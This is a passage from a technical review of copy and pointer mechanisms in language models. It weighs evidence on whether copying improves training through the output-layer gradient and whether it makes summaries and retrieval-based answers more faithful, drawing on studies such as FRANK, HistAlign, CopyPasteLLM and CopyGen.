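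An older result fits both readings. In *Training Language Models with Memory Augmentation*, Zhong, Lei and Chen (2022) gave a 247-million-parameter transformer a cache that compares the current state with earlier ones in the same text. Adding the cache to an already trained model lowered perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 18.70 to 18.26, while training the model with the cache lowered it to 17.76. Godey and Artzi suggest that the gradient bottleneck may explain why joint training matters. Zhong and colleagues describe a simpler mechanism, in which training makes the states that precede the same word more similar, so the cache finds better matches.

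According to Murugan, convincing evidence for a harmful bottleneck would come from an experiment that supplies the missing signal by another route, leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and shows that actual training improves across sizes and tasks. The blocked-gradient comparison comes closer to this than narrowing the output layer does, because the two versions share an architecture. But the pointer sends back its own error, about positions in the context, rather than the part of the error that the output layer loses. Godey and Artzi also ran the comparison at only one size.

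### Models that predict bytes

Godey and Artzi trained models that read and write single bytes. These models have 257 possible outputs (the 256 byte values and a document separator), fewer than the 576 numbers in their hidden states. The output layer can therefore express any set of probabilities, and none of the error signal has to be lost when it passes back through that layer during training.

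The copy head brought no gain. The ordinary model finished with a loss of 0.6908 nats per byte, and the model with a copy head finished at 0.6918. The second model did use its copy head, giving copying an average weight of 0.11, slightly more than in the token-level model.

The experiment should have detected a gain of the usual size, even with one run of each model. The models saw 20 billion bytes, which Godey and Artzi equate to about 5 billion tokens, or about four bytes per token. At that ratio, the token-level gain of 0.031 nats per token is about 0.008 nats per byte, eight times the difference between the two byte-level models. The quarter of that gain that remained when the gradient was blocked would be only 0.002 nats per byte, which could easily go undetected with one run of each. The result therefore does not rule out a small benefit from access or expressivity.

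Both output-layer accounts predict that the gain disappears, so the experiment does not help to choose between them. It counts against direct access as the main cause, but less strongly than it first appears to, because switching to bytes changes more than the output layer:

- The context was 2,048 bytes long, or about 500 tokens, while the token-level models had 2,048 tokens. Fewer names and phrases come up twice in a text a quarter as long.
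- Copying one byte provides little information. In a text about Buhari and Jonathan, a token-level pointer can rule out nearly every other name at once. A byte-level pointer chooses a "B" or a "J", and most letters of the alphabet already occur somewhere in the context.
- No output is short of practice. With 20 billion training examples, each of the 257 outputs gets about 78 million on average, compared with about 400,000 for each of 49,152 tokens. If pointers help because rare tokens have poor output vectors, as the early papers argued, that benefit would also shrink.

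Testing several vocabulary sizes between 257 and 49,152 entries, with the same text and the same context length in words, would be more informative. Murugan argued that the gain from fixing a real bottleneck should grow predictably with its severity. If the gradient account is right, the pointer should start to help once the vocabulary has more than 576 entries, the number of dimensions in the hidden state, and should help more as the vocabulary grows.

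### SpamLang with half a million symbols

In SpamLang, each sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol. To test their copy-head models, Godey and Artzi extended the task to vocabularies of 8,000 to 512,000 symbols, again with hidden states of 576 numbers. The model with a copy head solved the task at every size, while the ordinary model got 34 per cent of its predictions right at the largest size.

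However, the pointer can hardly fail in this task, because every position in the context holds the same symbol and the pointer outputs it however it spreads its weights. The model only has to learn always to copy, which it can learn from any symbol. Its success therefore does not require a better signal to the backbone. Blocking the pointer's gradient would test this, since the model should still succeed.

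Lost signal is only one possible cause of the ordinary model's failure. The model may also have seen too few examples of each symbol. The first SpamLang experiment in *Lost in Backpropagation* used 5,000 training steps of 128 sequences each, or 640,000 sequences in all. If Godey and Artzi kept these settings, a vocabulary of 512,000 symbols would leave an average of 1.25 sequences per symbol. About 29 per cent of the symbols would then never appear in training, and only about 36 per cent would appear in two or more sequences. The second figure is close to the model's accuracy of 34 per cent, though this may be a coincidence.

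Longer sequences may not make up for having too few sequences per symbol. In Murugan's shuffled-pairing test, with four sequences per symbol, the model learned no more from sequences of 64 repeats than from sequences of one.

Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, trained small transformers on logic puzzles such as "If A then B" while keeping 100 tokens out of the training data. In the output layer, the vectors of these tokens became nearly identical, so the model could not tell them apart. An unseen token is never the right answer, so training pushes the vectors of all unseen tokens in much the same way. Weight decay, a common training setting that steadily shrinks a model's weights, then pulls these vectors together.

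For a basic form of training, Lazić and colleagues prove that the distance between two such vectors changes at each step by a factor of at most

$$1 - \eta\lambda + \eta r^2 p$$

where η is the learning rate, λ the strength of the weight decay, r the greatest length a hidden state can have, and p the highest probability the model gives to either token. Once p is small enough, the factor falls below 1. With η = 0.01, λ = 0.1 and r²p = 0.02, it is 0.9992, and after 5,000 steps the distance is at most 2 per cent of what it was. They found a similar collapse in experiments with AdamW, the training method that Godey and Artzi used.

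Lazić and colleagues also added a copy route, which mixes the input vectors of earlier tokens into the final hidden state. That state still passes through the output layer, where the unseen tokens are hard to tell apart. The route worked reliably only when they also varied the training data and either froze the word vectors or periodically reset them. A pointer avoids this problem because it outputs the token at a chosen position without using the output layer to distinguish between tokens. This advantage is unrelated to gradient compression.

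*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) proves that a simplified transformer with very long vectors does not learn to copy unseen symbols, and that adding one parameter to each attention head solves this. This is another copying failure that the output layer's bottleneck cannot explain, because longer vectors ease that bottleneck.

Missing examples cannot explain the whole SpamLang result either. The ordinary model still struggled with 131,072 symbols, when each symbol appeared in about five sequences and the model had seen nearly all of them. A fair test would increase the number of sequences in proportion to the vocabulary. If ordinary models still failed, the case that lost signal is the cause would be much stronger.

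### Tokens that the model does not copy

The 1.7-billion-parameter models with a copy head also predicted tokens better when they gave the copy token almost no probability, which is hard to explain by access and expressivity alone. Godey and Artzi take this as a sign of a better-trained backbone. The cause could be a better training signal, or the pointer could free the backbone from some of the copying.

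The blocked-gradient model could help separate the two explanations, because its pointer takes over some copying without sending any gradient back. If that model also predicts uncopied tokens better than the ordinary model does, freed capacity explains part of the gain. Godey and Artzi reported only its overall loss.

The gains were also smaller on uncopied tokens than on copied ones. In most cases the advantage grew with the probability of the copy token, and it was largest for the windowed model.

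The standard tests show a similar pattern. Scores on LAMBADA, where the answer often appears earlier in the passage, rose by 2.5 to 4.0 points. The average score on the other six tests rose by 0.3 points with either full or windowed attention and fell by 0.1 in the hybrid model. If the copy head trains a better backbone, the improvement has so far had little effect on tasks that do not require copying.

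## Are the summaries more factual, or only closer to the source's wording?

The evidence on whether copying makes text more accurate comes from summarisation, and nearly all of it concerns faithfulness to the source rather than truth. The broadest comparison for transformers is by Chang and colleagues, who gave pretrained T5 and BART models new output designs and then trained them to summarise.

### FactCC scores by model size

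Chang and colleagues scored the summaries for faithfulness with FactCC, where higher scores are better. The combined design in this table uses pointers to both the article and the summary so far. It also uses separate hidden vectors for words in the article, words already in the summary and the most likely other words.

| Model | Parameters | CNN/Daily Mail: plain | CopyNet | Combined | XSum: plain | CopyNet | Combined |
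|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 61 million | 0.462 | 0.482 | 0.481 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.273 |
| BART-Base | 140 million | 0.479 | 0.484 | 0.483 | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.242 |
| T5-Base | 224 million | 0.478 | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.249 | 0.253 | 0.260 |
| BART-Large | 407 million | 0.495 | 0.487 | 0.500 | 0.263 | 0.258 | 0.248 |

On both CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, CopyNet raised T5-Small's score by 0.020 but lowered BART-Large's. A pointer sentinel gave BART-Large its best score on CNN/Daily Mail, 0.502. On XSum, the plain BART-Large scored higher than every alternative.

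Each collection has about 11,000 test articles. If the scores were independent yes-or-no verdicts on that many summaries, chance could produce differences of up to about 0.013. T5-Small's gains are larger, but most of the differences in the other models are not. This estimate leaves out variation between training runs.

Chang and colleagues suggest that smaller models gain more because their word vectors have fewer dimensions, so unwanted words are more likely to lie between the wanted ones. Another possible reason is that larger models copy better with attention.

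The gain in T5-Small does not depend on pointing. The model scored 0.475 on CNN/Daily Mail with separate hidden vectors for article words and summary words but no pointer. A third vector for the 20 most likely words raised this to 0.482, the same as CopyNet. With the third vector alone, which does not use information about which words are in the article, the model scored 0.474 on CNN/Daily Mail but only 0.256 on XSum, so knowing which words the article contains seems to matter more on XSum.

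Another measure is the overlap between the names in the generated summaries and those in the human summaries. With CopyNet, T5-Small used more names on CNN/Daily Mail, but the overlap fell slightly, from 0.462 to 0.458. On BookSum, a collection of passages from stories, it rose from 0.149 to 0.183. Chang and colleagues suggest that copying helps more with stories because a character called John has no meaning outside the text, whereas a model has already learned who Obama is.

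They did not ask people to check the summaries. They warn that their designs usually copy more words from the source, which may not be a desirable way to raise factuality. Their tables do not report how extractive the summaries were, so the higher scores could come entirely from more copying.

### Human judgements on CNN/Daily Mail

Human annotators have checked summaries by the older pointer-generator for factual errors. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) had three annotators compare every summary sentence with its article, using 250 articles each from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. A summary counted as wrong if most annotators found an error in at least one sentence.

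Pagnoni and colleagues found that on CNN/Daily Mail, 74.8 per cent of the summaries by a recurrent model without a pointer were wrong, compared with 26.5 per cent for the pointer-generator. This is the strongest evidence from human evaluation that copying makes summaries more faithful. However, the study used summaries that other researchers had released, so the two systems may have differed in more than the pointer.

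However, Bottom-Up, a pointer-generator with an extra component that selects phrases to copy, was wrong 62.6 per cent of the time. BART, a pretrained transformer without a pointer, was wrong 23.8 per cent of the time. A pointer was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for faithful summaries.

The systems also differed in the types of error they made. The table shows roughly how many summaries out of 100 contained each type, estimated by multiplying each system's overall error rate by the share of each type. One summary can contain several types. An entity error is a wrong person or thing, or a wrong attribute of one. A coreference error is a pronoun or similar expression that refers to the wrong thing or to nothing.

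| System | Any error | Entity | Not in the article | Coreference | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model, no pointer | 75 | 34 | 10 | 11 | 18 |
| Pointer-generator | 27 | 12 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Bottom-Up | 63 | 35 | 4 | 11 | 13 |
| BART | 24 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The pointer-generator made up much less than the model without a pointer and mixed up fewer people and things, as See and colleagues had claimed, but it made about as many coreference errors. A correctly copied pronoun can still refer to the wrong person in the summary.

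### Human judgements on XSum

On XSum, Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in 96.9 per cent of the pointer-generator's summaries, the same rate as for a transformer trained from scratch without a pointer. The rate was 83.7 per cent for a transformer that started from the pretrained model BERT.

Maynez and colleagues had examined summaries by the same systems for 500 articles. They counted a summary as hallucinated only when all three annotators had marked at least one word in it as hallucinated. Their error rates are lower, probably in large part because this rule is stricter. They also used sources such as Wikipedia to check whether the unfaithful summaries were true. The table shows percentages of summaries.

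| System | Misuses source material | Adds unsupported material | Faithful | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 19.9 | 63.3 | 24.7 | 27.3 |
| Convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 21.5 | 26.9 |
| Transformer from scratch | 19.1 | 68.1 | 20.7 | 25.3 |
| Transformer started from BERT | 16.9 | 64.1 | 26.9 | 34.7 |
| Human summaries | 7.4 | 73.1 | 23.1 | Not checked |

Of the four systems, the pointer-generator added unsupported material least often but misused material from the article most often. Maynez and colleagues conclude that it copies well but cannot draw inferences. The evidence for this contrast is weak, because the systems did not differ significantly in how often they misused material. Only the convolutional network added unsupported material significantly more often than the pointer-generator.

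Only the last column directly measures whether the summaries are true. Counting summaries that are true but unfaithful to the article adds 2.6 points for the pointer-generator and 7.8 for the model initialized from BERT. Pretraining can supply a true fact that the article leaves out, such as the year of an election, but a pointer cannot. The three systems without pretraining did not differ significantly on this measure, so there is no good evidence that the pointer made summaries more factual.

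XSum is also a weak test of copying, because the pointer-generator rarely copies there. *To Point or Not to Point* (Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that the model gave copying an average weight of 80 per cent on CNN/Daily Mail but only 17 per cent on XSum, where it copied mainly names and parts of quotations. In one XSum summary, the model correctly copied "smiler", the name of a rollercoaster, but said firefighters were still searching for a man, although the article described the rescue in the past tense.

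### Copied text is faithful almost by default

A summary that copies whole sentences rarely contradicts its source. *FEQA* (2020), which proposes another measure of faithfulness, reports that factual errors become more common as summary sentences become more abstractive. A pointer could therefore reduce errors by making a model paraphrase less, without improving its understanding of the article.

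The pointer-generator paraphrases very little on CNN/Daily Mail. In See and colleagues' summaries, it placed an average weight of only 17 per cent on generating words, with the rest on copying. Boutkan, Rau and colleagues (2019) report in *Point-less* that more than 30 per cent of its sentences are exact copies. Weber and colleagues found that 28.7 per cent of the 25-word sequences in its summaries also appeared in the article, while human summaries had almost no such overlap. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that heavy copying may explain its low error rate.

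Even the 17 per cent figure overstates how much new wording the model produces. Wilber and colleagues found that full stops made up 5 per cent of the tokens but 22 per cent of the total weight on generation. About half of the five-token sequences ending in a full stop also occurred in the source article, so the model often generated text it could have copied.

Two experiments reduced copying in an already trained model. Weber and colleagues penalised candidate summaries whose average weight on generation was below 0.4. The share of copied 25-word sequences fell from 28.7 to 3.9 per cent, and ROUGE-1 fell from 38.8 to 36.2. They did not measure faithfulness, but one of their examples contains a new error. The article said that photographs of detainee abuse would not become public right away, and the less extractive summary said they "may have been made public right away".

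Wilber and colleagues instead set a minimum, p<sub>min</sub>, for the weight on generation, p<sub>gen</sub>:

$$p_{\text{gen}}^{*} = p_{\min} + (1 - p_{\min})\,p_{\text{gen}}$$

With a minimum of 0.75, a generation weight that would normally be 0.2 becomes 0.8. One example used an article about the footballer Raheem Sterling, who was 20 and had scored six goals that season. With no minimum, the summary gave the number of goals correctly. With a minimum of 0.75, it gave six goals in one sentence and three in the next. When the model could only generate words and not copy them, the summary described a 19-year-old and invented a match between the two Manchester clubs.

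These examples show that the model's accuracy depends on copying, but not how accurate it would have been if trained without a pointer. Boutkan and colleagues suggest that the model learns to rely on the pointer early in training, which leaves the generator undertrained. If so, the model would do worse when forced to generate than one trained without a pointer.

### False statements made of copied words

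Copying whole sentences can also mislead. Suppose an article reads "Buhari beat Jonathan. Jonathan conceded by telephone. He had been president since 2010." A summary that copies only the first and last sentences would read "Buhari beat Jonathan. He had been president since 2010." Both sentences are exact copies, but "He" now seems to refer to Buhari.

*Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) identifies five types of faithfulness problem in summaries made entirely of extracted text. References to people or things can be wrong or incomplete, and so can links between statements, such as "but" or "therefore". The fifth type is other misleading information.

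The pointer-generator can also make errors within a sentence when it shortens source sentences and joins the pieces. For example, See and colleagues' model wrongly limited Buhari's promise to fight corruption to the northeast of Nigeria. Wilber and colleagues found that the pointer-generator gave more weight to generation at larger grammatical boundaries, which supports the view that it generates words to join copied fragments. It can join them grammatically without any check that the resulting sentence is true.

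*Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention* (2019) notes that people are likely to overlook these errors because the sentences are grammatical. In Pagnoni and colleagues' study, when two annotators marked a coreference error and the third disagreed, the third saw no error at all in about 70 per cent of cases. The researchers think readers who know the article subconsciously fill in the missing reference. Error rates based on human annotation may therefore make copying look safer than it is.

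### Comparing systems that copy equally

Researchers can test whether a system is more faithful for a reason other than copying by comparing it with one that copies just as much. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) did this in *Faithful or Extractive?* with BART models that wrote headlines for news articles from the Gigaword collection. They divided the training examples into four groups by how many of the headline's words came from the article, and trained one model on each group. Annotators then judged 200 headlines from each model.

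| Model | Words taken from the article (%) | Judged faithful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most abstractive group | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| Second group | 60.6 | 79.5 |
| Third group | 73.6 | 86.7 |
| Most extractive group | 86.9 | 89.2 |
| All training data | 76.1 | 83.3 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 |

The four group models had no special method for avoiding errors, but those that copied more were more faithful. Joining their results gives a curve of the faithfulness to expect at each level of copying.

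Loss truncation, which leaves out of training the examples that the model predicts worst, scored 3.9 points higher than training on all the data, but it also copied more. On the curve, that level of copying corresponds to a score of about 87.8 per cent, slightly above loss truncation's actual score, so the extra copying is enough to explain the apparent improvement.

From the four group models' headlines, the selector picks the most abstractive one that a classifier judges faithful. It scored 84.2 per cent for faithfulness, above the roughly 81.7 per cent that the curve gives for the same level of copying. Ladhak and colleagues also made this kind of choice using human judgements instead of a classifier. Of the headlines chosen that way, 98 per cent were faithful although only 64 per cent of their words came from the articles, so more paraphrasing does not have to mean more errors.

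None of these models had a pointer. The same method would work for Chang and colleagues' summarisers: researchers could train plain T5-Small models at several levels of copying and check whether CopyNet scores higher than they do at the same level of copying. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether CopyNet's gain of 0.020 comes from more copying, better copying or both.

### How reliable FactCC is

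FactCC scores rise with copying, so FactCC alone cannot show whether summaries are more factual or only closer to the source's wording. Ladhak and colleagues found this rise on Gigaword for FactCC and two other automatic measures. Copying makes it easy to score well on a measure that compares a summary only with its source. Maynez and colleagues point out that an article always supports its own first sentence, so they recommend combining such measures with a comparison to a human summary.

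FactCC also largely misses the coreference errors that the pointer-generator still makes, because it checks one summary sentence at a time against the article. In the invented Buhari example, "He had been president since 2010" appears in the article word for word, so FactCC would probably accept it. Pagnoni and colleagues found that FactCC's scores barely correlated with errors in references and in the links between statements. It was better at detecting errors within a single statement, such as a wrong name.

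After adjustment for average differences between systems and collections, the correlation between FactCC's scores and human judgments was 0.36 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.07 on XSum, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The rank correlation on XSum was higher, at 0.25. On CNN/Daily Mail, FactCC agreed with people better on summaries by models without pretraining, so it is less suitable for pretrained models such as T5 and BART.

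One reason is that FactCC was trained on artificial errors. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, found that simple artificial errors do not reflect the mistakes models make on abstractive datasets like XSum. Ladhak and colleagues had to retrain FactCC on human judgements before using it in their selector.

Scores from different papers are not comparable either. For plain BART-Large on CNN/Daily Mail, Chang and colleagues report 0.495 and Wan and colleagues report 72.6 out of 100. This gap, for nominally the same model, is more than ten times the improvement from adding CopyNet to T5-Small.

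### HistAlign: training the copying memory

Wan and colleagues offer stronger evidence that copying can help a large pretrained model, because they asked people to judge the results. Their method, HistAlign, trains a pointer-like cache with a second loss. For summarisation, the cache stores the encoder's hidden state for each article token.

The second loss ranks the stored tokens by how similar their words are to the correct next word. For a stored state h<sub>i</sub> whose token is the correct word, and a state h<sub>j</sub> further down the ranking with a different word, the loss is

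$$\max\big(0,\; \text{sim}(h_t, h_j) - \text{sim}(h_t, h_i) + (j-i)\lambda\big)$$

where h<sub>t</sub> is the current state, sim measures similarity and λ sets the required margin. Suppose λ is 0.1, the correct word is first in the ranking with a similarity of 2.0, and the fifth word has 1.9. The required lead is 0.4 and the actual lead is 0.1, so the loss is 0.3. Less similar words have to trail by more.

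Wan and colleagues tested how GPT-2 Small's cache ranked words without the output layer, using the templates with two correct answers, such as "king" and "woman". The cache never ranked the two correct words first and second after ordinary training, but it did so 58.6 per cent of the time with HistAlign. Llama-2-7B solved the task without a cache after fine-tuning, so this test does not show that larger models need one.

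The next table gives results for BART-Large on XSum. DAE is a classifier that checks the grammatical relations between words in a summary against the article. The human judgements cover 100 articles.

| Measure | No cache | Cache, ordinary training | HistAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 22.16 | 22.94 | 23.07 |
| DAE errors (lower is better) | 67.96 | 66.34 | 63.18 |
| Names and other entities also found in the article (%) | 72.72 | 74.25 | 75.71 |
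| ROUGE-L (overlap with the human summary) | 36.41 | 36.50 | 35.45 |
| Judged faithful by people (%) | 19.33 | 20.00 | 26.33 |

HistAlign scored 7 points higher than plain BART in human evaluation, a statistically significant improvement. People rated the two models' summaries about equally informative. HistAlign's lower ROUGE-L score is less worrying on XSum than it would be on other datasets, because XSum's human-written reference summaries often contain details that the article does not support.

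FactCC rose by only 0.9 points, even though people noticed an improvement. This also weakens Chang and colleagues' negative result for BART-Large on XSum, since they relied on FactCC. On CNN/Daily Mail, HistAlign raised FactCC from 72.6 to 74.9 and lowered DAE errors from 7.0 to 5.7, but Wan and colleagues did not report human judgements for that dataset.

HistAlign's gain on XSum came from its training rather than from lifting the softmax bottleneck, the limit on what the output layer can express. An ordinary cache lifts that limit too, but it barely changed the human score. HistAlign's second loss also changes the model's hidden states, so part of the benefit might remain with the cache switched off. Wan and colleagues did not report that test, nor did they compare models at equal extractiveness. The rise in entities taken from the article suggests that HistAlign copies more names.

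The gains were smaller on LogicNLG, where the model describes a data table. HistAlign raised the model's scores on three of four faithfulness measures by 0.2 to 1.7 points, but the score for whether statements follow logically from the table fell from 53.5 to 53.1.

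## Does more copying help when the output layer is left unchanged?

A pointer gives a model access to the source, lets it express a wider range of probabilities and adds a second route for the training signal. The converse test makes the model copy more while leaving the output layer unchanged, so any gain must come from copying or from something else the model learned along with it. Researchers have tried this by prompting and training models to quote, by steering a model's choices as it writes, and by attaching an untrained memory to an already trained model.

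### Prompting a model to quote

*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) begins with RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied documents, with unsupported words marked by annotators. On its 839 questions, the models that copied more had fewer unsupported words. This is weak evidence, because there were only six models and they differed in many other ways.

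They measured copying by coverage, the share of the answer's words that lie in copied runs, and by density, the sum of the squared run lengths divided by the length of the answer. Squaring gives long runs more weight. If a ten-word answer contains copied runs of five and three words, its coverage is 0.8 and its density is (25 + 9) / 10 = 3.4. A single run of eight words would give the same coverage but a density of 6.4.

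Three prompts raised both measures. In CP-Order, the model only selects relevant sentences and puts them in order. CP-Link also adds joining sentences of up to 15 words. In CP-Refine, the model drafts an answer freely, and a second copy of the model criticises the draft until it contains enough quoted text.

The table shows results for DeepSeek-V3, averaged over three datasets. The automatic score comes from two classifiers that compare the answer with the context. The rating comes from another language model, which compared answers in pairs and looked for altered details and false links between separate facts.

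| Prompt | Automatic faithfulness score | Rating in paired comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the context | 71.9 | 1,477 |
| Answer with citations | 74.6 | 1,477 |
| CP-Link | 80.5 | 1,390 |
| CP-Order | 91.0 | 1,573 |
| CP-Refine | 88.9 | 1,583 |

The model's weights were the same in every row, so neither account of the output layer can explain the differences. The automatic scores are weaker evidence than the ratings, because a copied sentence is almost by definition supported by its source. On the usual scale for such ratings, CP-Refine's 106-point lead over the first prompt means it wins about 65 per cent of comparisons.

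Despite copying heavily, CP-Link had the lowest rating with DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B, though not with the other two models tested. The sentences that join its copied text are the likely cause, since the pointer-generator also made false statements where it joined copied fragments.

### Training a model to prefer quotations

Long and colleagues then trained models to quote without special prompts, and called the result CopyPasteLLM. They used 365 questions with their contexts: 241 from FaithEval, 108 from PubMedQA and 16 from RAGTruth. DeepSeek-V3 wrote up to six answers to each, three with the quoting prompts and three without. Automatic filters removed answers that were unfaithful, irrelevant or clumsy, or that copied too little, and the judging model picked the best of the rest.

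When a question had a known answer, they added it to the best quoting response and added wrong answers to the others, a step they call answer stamping. Each question yielded about five pairs of a preferred and a rejected response.

The training method, direct preference optimisation, raises the probability of the preferred response y<sub>w</sub> relative to the rejected one y<sub>l</sub>. With p<sub>0</sub> for the model before training, the loss is

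$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{p(y_w)}{p_0(y_w)} - \beta \ln\frac{p(y_l)}{p_0(y_l)}\right)$$

where β was 0.3. At the start both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training raises the first to 2 and lowers the second to −1, the loss falls to 0.34.

CopyPasteLLM has no pointer mechanism. Training changed only small matrices added to the attention and feed-forward layers, and the gradient still reached them through the ordinary output layer. CopyPasteLLM's gains therefore cannot come from a more expressive output layer or a less compressed gradient.

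Most of the tests use false contexts to see whether the model follows the text or its stored knowledge. FaithEval's counterfactual part pairs science questions with passages that support a wrong answer. ConFiQA alters a single fact from Wikidata, one fact in a chain, or every fact in a chain. An answer counts as correct if it agrees with the altered text. The table gives accuracy for versions of Llama-3-8B.

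| Method | FaithEval | ConFiQA, single fact | ConFiQA, one false link | ConFiQA, all links false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer only from the context | 67.1 | 51.5 | 53.3 | 37.3 |
| Context-DPO (18,000 examples, including ConFiQA) | 80.2 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 92.1 |
| CopyPasteLLM (365 examples) | 92.8 | 83.6 | 80.9 | 86.8 |

ConFiQA is a stricter test of CopyPasteLLM than FaithEval, because CopyPasteLLM's training included 241 FaithEval questions, though not the 759 used for testing. Context-DPO, another preference-training method, had the same kind of advantage on ConFiQA. CopyPasteLLM improved greatly over the prompt on both benchmarks.

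The models had to answer with a single option letter, however, so this accuracy doesn't measure copying. Long and colleagues also had the models write out their reasoning and checked whether it contained the expected answer. On FaithEval it did in 37.2 per cent of CopyPasteLLM's responses, 36.7 per cent of Context-DPO's and 34.2 per cent with the prompt alone. They attribute the low rates to the length of FaithEval's answers, which makes an exact match difficult. Still, the large gain in accuracy came mainly from a greater tendency to follow the passage.

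With unaltered passages, average accuracy across three base models rose from 90.3 to 95.7 per cent. Almost all of the gain came from ConFiQA's questions about chains of facts, where accuracy rose from 84.5 to 94.4 per cent. In this test the passage's answer is also the true one, so the gain is evidence that factuality improves when the source is right. But ConFiQA's options included "unknown", and part of the gain may have come from models choosing it less often rather than reading better.

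On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, training helped much more when experts had readily agreed on the answer. On those questions, it raised Llama-3-8B's score from 75.5 to 86.9 per cent. On questions where the experts had first disagreed, the model's score rose only from 48.9 to 51.3 per cent, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell slightly. Long and colleagues suggest that ambiguous contexts may contain no passage that settles the question, so the model has nothing useful to quote.

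### Context against stored knowledge

Long and colleagues ran two ablations with Llama-3.1-8B on ConFiQA. When they built the training pairs from ordinary responses instead of quoting ones, the model did consistently worse than CopyPasteLLM, so the quotations helped. When they kept the quotations but left out answer stamping, accuracy often fell close to that of the untrained model. The quotations alone therefore did little for accuracy, and the model also had to learn to commit to the answer that the context supported.

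One study ran a model with and without the context to see which source of knowledge it used. Suppose an altered article says only that Jonathan won Nigeria's election, and the model answers "Buhari" without the article. With the article, a high score for "Jonathan" counts as use of the context, and a high score for "Buhari" counts as use of stored knowledge. The study recorded such scores at each step of the model's reasoning.

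CopyPasteLLM gave more weight to words from the context than the base model did, and did so earlier in the response. It also gave less weight to words from stored knowledge. In two-dimensional plots of the hidden states, the states linked to context words largely overlapped with the base model's, while those linked to stored knowledge had moved. Long and colleagues conclude that training lowered the model's confidence in its stored knowledge and left its processing of the context mostly intact.

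The first finding partly follows from the method, because a model trained to quote will give high scores to words in the context. The plots are also weak evidence, since reducing thousands of dimensions to two can distort distances. Still, the conclusion fits the option-letter results, where the model followed the passage without quoting it.

They also propose that once the model has copied one word, its induction heads can find that word in the context and retrieve the next, which keeps the response close to the source. They did not test this by removing those heads.

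More copying did not always improve accuracy. *CoCoLex* (2025) describes a method that mixes a copy distribution into a model's output during generation, with a weight that depends on the model's confidence, and reports more faithful text on five legal datasets. When Long and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3-8B, it copied more than CopyPasteLLM, with a coverage of 0.99 against 0.84 and a density of 50 against 10. But only 17.9 per cent of its responses contained the expected FaithEval answer, about half the rate with a prompt alone. Long and colleagues call this blind copying. With the other two models, the method did slightly better than the prompt.

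### CopyGen: when to copy, how far and when to stop

*When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests the narrower skill of finding a requested passage in a long text and reproducing it exactly. Three tasks used passages from contracts, scientific articles and code, and a fourth used random strings that look like encryption keys. Both small and frontier models fail at exact copying.

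Their plug-in, CopyGen, leaves the model's weights frozen and makes three decisions:

1. It finds the longest stretch at the end of the output that also occurs in the source. If this stretch is long enough, a small trained component decides whether to start copying.
2. A second component proposes how many tokens to copy from that point.
3. The frozen model scores each proposed token, and CopyGen keeps the proposal up to the first token that fails.

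The test in the last step uses the margin, which is the source token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. A third component adds a correction b of limited size:

$$\text{margin} = o(x) - \max_{v \ne x} o(v), \qquad \text{accept } x \text{ if margin} + b > 0$$

where o(x) is the logit of source token x. Suppose four proposed tokens have margins of 6.0, 5.2, −0.3 and 4.1. Without a correction, copying stops after two tokens. A correction of 0.8 on the third lets all four through. At the end of the passage, a negative correction can stop the model from running on.

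Small corrections like these matter because most copying errors were near misses. In one random string, Qwen3-8B wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv", with a margin just below zero. In another case, it stopped after the first sentence of a two-sentence laboratory procedure.

The table shows how often Qwen3-8B's output was exactly right, in per cent.

| Task | Frozen model | With CopyGen | Fine-tuned, no CopyGen | Fine-tuned, with CopyGen |
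|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 16.31 | 34.75 | 96.45 | 96.45 |
| Scientific articles | 77.24 | 86.21 | 94.48 | 94.48 |
| Code | 80.35 | 96.51 | 97.82 | 98.25 |
| Random strings | 67.20 | 90.40 | 90.00 | 96.80 |
| Average | 60.28 | 76.97 | 94.69 | 96.50 |

CopyGen raised the average by almost 17 points without changing the backbone, so a better training signal to the backbone cannot be the cause. It is a less pure test than a quoting prompt because it changes the output layer's scores. But ordinary fine-tuning without a copy mechanism reached 94.69, so limited expressivity was not the main obstacle, and a transformer can learn this kind of copying from examples of the task.

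On the contract task, the frozen model had to return the right clauses in a structured format. Fine-tuning raised its score from 16 to 96 per cent, so it had probably not learned exactly what to return before then. A version of CopyGen trained only on articles and code left the contract score at 16.31, though CopyGen still helped with articles when trained without them and with code when trained without it.

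The ablations show that the benefit came from deciding where to copy. Without the learned correction, the average was 60.47, practically the same as for the frozen model. Adding a constant bonus of 1 to the margin, which makes the model favour the source everywhere, raised the average on the three realistic tasks from 57.97 to 59.45, while the learned correction raised it to 72.87.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a pointer-generator that copies whole passages on top of three frozen models. It averaged 32.06, compared with 51.85 for the models alone. A rule that always copied the longest match did even worse, averaging 26.32.

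Exact reproduction differs from factual accuracy because a model can copy a contract clause perfectly when the reader needed a different one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark measures exactness, not faithfulness more broadly.

### An untrained cache on a finished model

The cache that Godey and Artzi added to their finished models with 1.7 billion parameters is the opposite extreme, copying with no training at all. It weights each earlier hidden state h<sub>τ</sub> by its match with the current one, h<sub>t</sub>:

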